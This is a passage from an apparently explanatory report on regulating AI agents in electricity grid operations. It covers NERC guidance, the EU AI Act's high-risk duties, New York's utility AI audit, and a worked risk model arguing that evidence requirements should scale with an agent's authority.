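NERC's standards are enforceable in the United States, but its work on AI in control rooms has so far been advisory, including a 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations. Texas RE, which oversees reliability in most of Texas, held a talk in March on examples of AI in grid operations and ways to reduce the risks (Texas RE, 2026). Existing standards still apply to a company that uses AI, so the company remains responsible if an agent opens the wrong line.

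The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, classes an AI system as high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in the supply of electricity. Makers of such systems must manage risks, keep logs and allow people to oversee the system and stop it in a safe state. On a grid, a safe state may require a working fallback controller as well as a stop button.

These duties were originally set to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the following spring the European Parliament and member governments backed a new date of December 2, 2027. A system already in service when the duties begin would be subject to them only if its design later changed significantly. Regulators will have to decide whether a new version of a model counts as such a change.

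The Act may also miss tools that affect safety indirectly. A controller that switches reactors to prevent overvoltage would probably count as a safety component. A demand forecasting tool might not, although inaccurate forecasts contributed to a power shortage in South Australia in 2017.

As a first step, New York regulators launched an audit on September 17 of how gas, water and electric utilities already use AI (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). Utilities must report twice a year on how they use AI and on the type of model, with the first reports due within 60 days (The News International, 2026, *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use*). This reporting duty is binding, but it does not restrict what utilities may do.

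King (2026), in *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, names facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service as typical uses. None of these gives AI control of grid equipment. The reports could show whether any utility has given AI that control. An inventory would also give regulators a list of companies to contact when a widely used model proves faulty.

### The safety cost of too many limits

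Limits can cause harm by preventing useful action. Strictly following the advice to keep a person in the loop would preserve delays like those from manually switching reactors in Spain, even where a simple automatic control would be safer. A long review also means the grid has to do without the scheme or carry less power in the meantime.

A company can compare these costs with those of a mistake. Suppose a grid has *D* emergencies a year and a controller fails in a share *q* of them. It also makes *N* routine decisions a year, each with a chance *w* of causing a serious incident. The expected number of bad outcomes is

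*Dq* + *Nw*

With two emergencies a year and operators who act too late in half of them, the grid has one bad outcome a year. A controller that failed in 1 percent of emergencies would reduce this to 0.02. But if it also made 105,000 routine decisions a year, and one in 100,000 caused an incident, those decisions would add 1.05 bad outcomes, bringing the total to 1.07, slightly worse than before.

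If the controller is armed only during the 400 most heavily loaded hours, it makes 4,800 routine decisions, which add about 0.05. The total falls to 0.07, provided that the emergencies occur in those hours. In this case, a well-chosen limit removes most of the harm while keeping most of the benefit.

Requiring proof of a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 before deployment would keep this controller out of service for years while operators went on missing half of all emergencies. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100 takes only 299 trials without a failure. Routine decisions would need stronger evidence because there are so many of them, but the company could gather much of it by running the controller without connecting it to equipment and comparing its choices with what operators did.

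This supports requiring more evidence for agents with more authority. Al-Refai and colleagues propose a framework for AI agents, modelled on aviation and car safety, that requires more evidence when a failure could do more harm. PRC-012-2 already does this in a modest way with its "limited impact" class. An agent that can move one generator by up to 50 MW might begin work after a few hundred successful trials, whereas an agent that can open 500 kV lines would need far more trials and a gate that engineers can analyse.
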